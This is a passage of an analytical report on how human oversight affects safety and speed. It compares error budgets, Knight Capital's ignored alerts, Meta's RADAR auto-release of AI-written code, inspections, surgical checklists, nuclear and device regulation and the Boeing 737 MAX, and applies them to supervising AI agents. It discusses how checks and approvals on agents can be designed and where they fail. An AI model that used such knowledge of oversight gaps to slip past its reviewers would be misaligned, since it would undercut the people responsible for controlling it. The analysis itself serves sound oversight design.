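4. Each failure uses up some of the budget. A bad release that stops every payment for ten minutes uses a quarter of it.
5. While some budget remains, the team may keep releasing. Once failures exceed the budget, it stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

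The rule gives developers a reason to want good oversight. If 5% of releases fail and each failure stops the service for ten minutes, a release uses half a minute of budget on average, and the team can make about 80 releases in four weeks before the budget runs out. A review that caught half of the bad releases would raise this to 160. A staged release that exposed only a tenth of customers before monitoring caught the fault would raise it to 800. In this example, limiting the damage allows five times as many releases as catching half of the faults, and it requires no approvals. These figures are averages, so a team that made 80 releases every four weeks would still exceed its budget in more than a third of those periods.

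An error budget also limits how long it takes to regain trust after a failure. If the budget covers a four-week window, an hour-long outage stops releases for at most four weeks, provided no further failures use up the budget. As with the military inspection rules described earlier, everyone knows the terms before anything fails.

Google recommends error budgets based on its own experience rather than a controlled comparison. A budget covers only the failures that monitoring counts, so a service that charged customers the wrong amount could appear to meet its target. It also treats all failed requests as equal, so a minute of failed payments would use as much of the budget as a minute of payments sent to the wrong people, even though the misdirected payments could do far more harm.

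### Knight Capital's unread emails

Measuring failures is useful only if somebody responds. Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in an October 2013 order.

In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the market. The system ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to install the code on one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order triggered it. The server no longer detected when an order was complete, so it sent millions of its own orders while handling 212 from customers.

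From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the order system and an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so the firm didn't act on the warning before trading began.

Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but had no procedure for dealing with it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers activate the old function too. A screen showed Knight's trading positions but not the limits, and it raised no automatic alarm, so someone had to know the limit and notice that the firm had passed it.

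Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so five minutes spent reading an alert and deciding what to do would have cost about $50 million at that rate. After 9:30, an automated check that stopped orders once the firm's exposure passed a limit would have been much more useful than a person responding to an alert. Before 9:30, a person had plenty of time, and a message to one engineer with the authority to keep the system offline might have been enough. The full version of Microsoft's reminder was popular partly because it identified the person who needed to act, whereas Knight's emails went to a whole group.

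Knight needed a $400 million rescue within a week and merged with a competitor the following year. Few software failures are so expensive, so the case is a poor guide to how much an alert is usually worth. But it shows why an organisation should count an alert as oversight only if someone is responsible for answering it and can stop the system.

### What carries over to AI agents

Meta already uses risk scores to decide which AI-written changes need a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within a day fell. In response, Meta built RADAR, which checks changes using fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. Changes that pass can go live without a person's approval. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released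 over 331,000.

According to Adams and colleagues, changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so perhaps they mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long.

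The low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because Meta sends it the safest changes. In the earlier tests on historical data, the riskier half of Meta's changes contained about 85% of the severe faults. The safer half would cause less than a fifth as many severe faults per change as the riskier half, even if nobody reviewed any changes. Meta could measure RADAR's effect by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers instead.

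RADAR's rules for extending autonomy may be more useful to other companies than its results. Meta gives its coding agent a separate set of instructions for each type of task, such as removing unused code, and judges each set on its own record. A set qualifies for automatic release only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected them. Automatic release starts with a low daily limit and covers only the safest 20% of changes. With a good record, it can expand to 2,000 changes a day and cover the safest 50%. Approved changes also wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

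This resembles the last step of the savings argument, in which a good record leads to lighter checks. As Lijo's audit calculation showed, such a record has to be long to provide much evidence. Meta requires a minimum number of changes but doesn't give the number.

The rest of this evidence applies only in part to autonomous AI, which differs from ordinary software in several ways. Meta's earlier risk models relied partly on the author's experience with a file, which is hard to interpret when the author is an AI model. Prime Video's model avoids this problem by scoring only the change itself. A company that adopts RADAR's 60-day rule should probably also restart the count whenever a supplier replaces the agent's underlying model.

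Reminders should help when an agent's finished pull request is waiting because a person forgot it. They would do little for an engineer facing hundreds of permission prompts, who needs fewer decisions to make. Google's short review times likewise depend on reviewers having a manageable number of small changes to read.

Whether an error budget is suitable depends mostly on whether a team can quickly undo the failures it allows. A company could sensibly give a coding agent an error budget for failed builds or brief outages, and reduce its autonomy when the budget runs out. But if an agent makes 100,000 payments a month, a 99.9% target would allow 100 of them to go to the wrong account. For actions like these, a company needs a check before the agent acts, and at Knight's trading speed that check would have to be automatic.

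## Inspections, checklists and licensing in safety-critical industries

For decades, some industries have required checks before people act, because failures can kill. Factories, hospitals, nuclear plants and aircraft makers have long records of how inspections and approvals affect safety. Fewer studies have also measured how these checks affect output or delay.

### Workplace inspections chosen at random

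Government safety inspectors often visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Injury rates also tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison makes inspections look effective. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar firms.

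Injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The ranges are wide, at about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, after converting from the logarithmic scale the paper seems to use. Levine and colleagues counted compensation claims instead of entries in the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which could make an inspection appear to cause injuries. Similarly, companies with mature AI governance report more rollbacks.

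Levine (2012), in testimony to the US Congress under the same title, gave the effects on business.

| | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Inspected firms were also slightly less likely to close, though that could be chance. "No detectable job loss" is accurate, but the data don't rule out real losses, especially in sales. Levine values the injuries avoided at roughly $230,000 per inspection over five years, about 10% of an average firm's annual payroll. A 2% fall in payroll, which the data also don't rule out, would total the same amount over five years.

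Levine also estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000. Only about $33,000 of that is lower compensation costs. The rest is savings on indirect costs, such as lost production, which Levine assumes are $2 to $5 for each dollar of compensation, based on a survey of business executives.

The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they didn't know which others had been in the draw. The US Department of Labor rates the paper's causal evidence as only "moderate" for this reason.

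A federal inspection programme later allowed a cleaner test because it used a lottery to decide which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the study, which the foundation supported and which covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Selection had no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

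That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors reached only 80% of the workplaces selected for inspection and also visited 24% of the others within the next three years. Dividing 3% by the difference of 56 percentage points gives an effect of about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates an effect of 9% over five years for the same programme. The 3% is the safer figure to rely on because it comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, but all three estimates are in the same direction.

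Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. Meta applies the same idea when it scores code changes for risk. A company that can't estimate how much a review would help could start by reviewing the work where its agents fail most.

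These inspections are closer to audits than to checkpoints, because most of the factory's work continues during the inspector's visit and while the firm repairs what the inspector finds. The studies therefore provide good evidence that outside audits can reduce harm without a visible loss of output, but little evidence about the effects of making work wait for approval.

### The surgical checklist

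A surgical checklist briefly delays surgery. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world and compared patients treated before and after (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Hospitals in many countries then adopted the checklist, and Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues measured the results there (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

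| | Eight hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Patients who went home the same day | about 10% | about 61% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant, but a fall of 0.06 percentage points over 106,370 operations would be about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The results are consistent with a fall in the odds of death of as much as 20%, but not with anything like the halving seen in the eight hospitals.

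Some of that halving may not have come from the checklist. At one of the eight hospitals, staff already carried out six key safety steps for 94% of patients before the checklist was introduced, and that share didn't change. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication, which the study didn't measure, could explain this, and so could staff taking more care during a study. The cause is easier to see at another hospital, where the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

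Ontario also had less room for improvement. Its patients had lower-risk operations, a fifth of them on the eye. Among the wealthier hospitals in the earlier study, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

The other likely reason is that some Ontario teams completed the form without having the conversation. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, generally based on what a member of their own staff told them. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports the reaction of Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the study. The doubt in the headline is reasonable, because publishing a compliance rate gives a hospital a reason to complete every form, and one nurse can do that alone while the surgeon prepares.

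Hospital staff do not always use surgical safety checklists as intended. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist* describes a nurse at a hospital in a low-income country who filled in the checklist during an operation while speaking to almost nobody. At the British hospitals in the study, staff read the items aloud, but colleagues were sometimes absent, distracted or busy with other preparations. Hospitals in Colorado had reported that the checklist was standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, collected 854 direct observations at ten hospitals and found that practice fell short.

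Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the surgical checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients but not for the others. This difference doesn't prove that proper use of the checklist saves lives, because staff have less time to fill it in when a patient is dying. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

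Results were better in Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of millions of hospital patients there, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% fall in surgical deaths. Patients who had no surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general can't easily explain the fall. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have contributed. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of special introduction or education.

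A company that requires people to approve its agents' actions can repeat Ontario's mistake by counting approvals. To measure how carefully reviewers read the actions, it would have to plant errors and check how many the reviewers catch.

### Minutes in the operating room

Few studies have timed operations with and without a checklist. *Impact of surgical checklists on the time of surgical processes* found that after a teaching hospital introduced checklists, surgery was shorter and patients spent less time in the operating room. It also cites an American study of 7,265 orthopaedic operations and an Australian study, neither of which found a difference.

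The largest time saving comes from dentistry. *Safer and faster*, an evaluation of a checklist for dental implants, reports a median reduction of 15 minutes, compared with an earlier average of about 75 minutes. It suggests that staff no longer had to stop to fetch materials or consult a colleague. This is plausible, since a checklist that takes two minutes would save time overall if it prevented more than one 20-minute search in every ten operations. But the comparison was with an earlier baseline, so the team may also have become faster through practice.

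These results give no sign that the checklist makes operations longer, and some reason to think it shortens operations that are often delayed by missing equipment. A coding agent could save time in the same way by confirming that it has the right permissions and test data before it starts, and nobody would have to wait for the check.

### Running reactors and building them

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers from rival companies, grade each plant. The federal regulator also keeps inspectors at the plants full-time.

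US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, so close inspection evidently didn't prevent them from running more. It is harder to tell whether inspection helped, because the new inspection regime covered every plant, leaving no comparison group. Most of the improvement also came more than a decade after the inspections began, when operators had more experience and had closed some of the worst reactors.

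A better comparison is the sale of almost half the country's 103 reactors, which began in the late 1990s. Before the sales, utilities owned these reactors and regulators set the price of their electricity. The new owners sold power at market prices. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates a 10% increase in operating performance with this change and the mergers that came with it, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. For a reactor that had been running at 85% of capacity, that is about 31 more days of full output a year.

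In their 2011 working paper, Davis and Wolfram value the gain at about $2.5 billion a year. That averages $50 million for each of some 50 reactors, or about $1.6 million for each extra day. This gives owners a strong reason both to hurry through maintenance and to prevent the faults that shut a reactor down.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested which of these mattered more by comparing changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. After the sales, safety improved and generation rose. Serious accidents are too rare to compare across a few dozen reactors, so this result is based on lesser events and can't show whether the chance of a disaster rose or fell. If the reactors sold had just had unusually bad years, some of the improvement would have happened without a sale.

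The change that economists call "deregulation" removed controls on prices, but safety inspectors stayed at all the reactors, whether or not they were sold. The results are consistent with the claim that, under constant inspection, owners who lose money whenever a plant stops can improve output and safety together. They don't show that less safety oversight would do the same. In a company that uses AI agents, the equivalent would be to make the team that wants faster releases also responsible for repairs, as an error budget does.

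During construction, however, a reactor has no output for better safety to protect. The cost of building US nuclear plants rose steeply from the 1970s, and critics often blame safety rules. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the increase by plant component. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety regulations account for only part of that increase.

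Safety rules may have caused half or more of the increase, because some soft costs may also come from them, if engineers have to redesign a part or workers stand idle until an inspector arrives. Low labour productivity also raised costs. At recent plants, it was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* notes that, contrary to expectations, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. If the cost of getting a design approved had been the main problem, the later plants should have been cheaper, because much of that work would already have been done. Rules that changed between plants or during construction could still have made each one more expensive. A strict rule that builders know from the start may delay them less than a moderate rule introduced during construction.

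### Going first with a new medical device

Licensing, which bars a maker from selling a product until a regulator approves it, causes the longest waits. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first maker of a new kind of device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than later makers, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the rest.

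Stern calculates that the extra delay adds more than 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a report on an earlier version of the research, gives the amount as $6.7 million, compared with an average total of $94 million. Smaller companies made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the new ones. The cost of going first may have discouraged them, although they may also have had fewer new devices to offer.

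Stern finds that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they were shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from working out what evidence the regulator wants, which later makers already know, rather than from the time it takes to evaluate new technology. The AI agents that Reid and colleagues describe as never leaving the experimental phase may be stuck for a similar reason. A company could shorten that wait by writing down what an agent has to demonstrate, and doing so before anyone applies to deploy one.

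Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the US regulator relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. The types with relaxed rules gained more and better new technology and attracted more firms. Small firms with little experience of regulation benefited most.

Deregulation can even make products safer, according to *Regulating the Innovators*, a research brief from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. Rogers's explanation is that firms take more care when they can't cite a regulator's approval as a defence against lawsuits. If so, the threat of lawsuits partly replaced prior approval. But the regulator presumably relaxed the rules for devices it already knew to be fairly safe. The result supports lighter checks for agents doing familiar work with a good record, but not dropping the first review.

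### How long Boeing took to recover

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software on both had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the original safety certification to Boeing's own employees. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA didn't clear it to fly again for 20 months.

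In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Boeing had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died, but this time the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA approved 47 a month in May 2026.

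Boeing was building 52 a month before the grounding. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that the company now aims to return to that rate about eight years after the second crash. Among the AI cases described earlier, only Cruise fared worse than Boeing.

The case also shows that an early check can cause far less delay than a later failure. Boeing delivered 74 of the aircraft in 2017, the first year. A more thorough certification that took six months longer would have delayed those 74 by six months each, or 444 aircraft-months. The grounding took nearly 400 aircraft out of service for 20 months, or almost 8,000 aircraft-months, not counting the aircraft Boeing built but couldn't deliver. A longer certification might have missed the fault, but even with only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the grounding, it would have saved time on average.

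That calculation uses hindsight, because most new aircraft types are never grounded. If only one type in 50 would be grounded, adding six months to the certification of all 50 would lose more time than it saved, even if it always prevented the grounding. The FAA could reduce the loss by reserving the longest reviews for software that can override the pilots.

The production limit explains only part of the slowdown. Boeing's output was well below the limit of 38 a month for most of 2024, partly because the company had slowed its factory to fix quality problems and partly because of a strike. Output reached the limit only around the middle of 2025, so the limit directly held back production for perhaps five months before the FAA raised it. More recently, output has taken longer than planned to settle at 47 a month because wing production has lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows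 Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

Other approvals have remained slow. Ostrower's *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* reports that the largest 737 Max was still waiting for certification in October 2026, nine years after Boeing launched it.

But airlines kept buying. Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, reports a backlog of 4,870 aircraft, more than eight and a half years of production at 47 a month. An airline that cancelled would have had to join a similar queue at Airbus. Users of AI agents can usually change suppliers much faster, so a supplier that loses their trust may have less time to win it back.

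### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Most harm in these industries is irreversible, so a check can be worth the time even if it rarely prevents harm. Suppose the surgical checklist takes a team of five people two minutes, or ten minutes of labour. If it had the effect seen in the eight hospitals, it would prevent one death in every 143 operations, using about 24 hours of labour. Even if the small change in Ontario were the true effect, preventing a death would take about 280 hours, which any hospital would consider worthwhile.

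Most of what AI agents do is unlike surgery or aviation. Few of their actions appear irreversible, and when a failure is quick to undo, even a careful review can take more time than it saves, as in the earlier five-minute example. The experience of surgery and aviation applies most directly to the few agent actions whose mistakes are also hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting the only copy of something or controlling a machine near people.

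A surgical team might run through its checklist several times a day, and it still skips items, while an engineer can face several hundred requests from an agent in that time. The checklist studies therefore probably overstate how well people would do with agents. A program can verify many of the items on a checklist, such as whether a backup exists, without the risk that someone ticks a box to please a manager. But it checks only what somebody thought to include, whereas the surgical pause is partly meant to let people raise concerns that aren't on the list.

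Inspectors in these industries are independent of the people whose work they check. A factory manager can't tell a government inspector to hurry because an order is late. Even nominally independent checks can lose their independence, as happened when Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. With AI agents, the person approving the actions is usually the person who wants the task finished. If independence is part of the reason inspections work, a company that has users supervise their own agents can't expect the same benefit.

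AI also changes much faster. A reactor runs for decades, and the effect of a workplace inspection in California lasted at least five years. A company may replace the model behind its agent several times in the 28 months that the first maker of a new medical device waits for approval. By then, a licence for one version would cover a product that nobody uses. A better approach for agents would be to approve a type of task, limit what any agent may do, and test again whenever the model changes. Meta already judges its coding agent task by task.

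Agents that run on the same model share its faults, so a serious failure by one may force a company to suspend all of them. Regulators had good reason to ground every 737 MAX after the second crash because all of the planes had the same software. Surgeons, by contrast, make their mistakes separately, so one surgeon's error is no reason to close every operating room. A company can limit the risk of a full suspension by moving its agents to a new model a few at a time and keeping the old one ready, provided its supplier still offers it.
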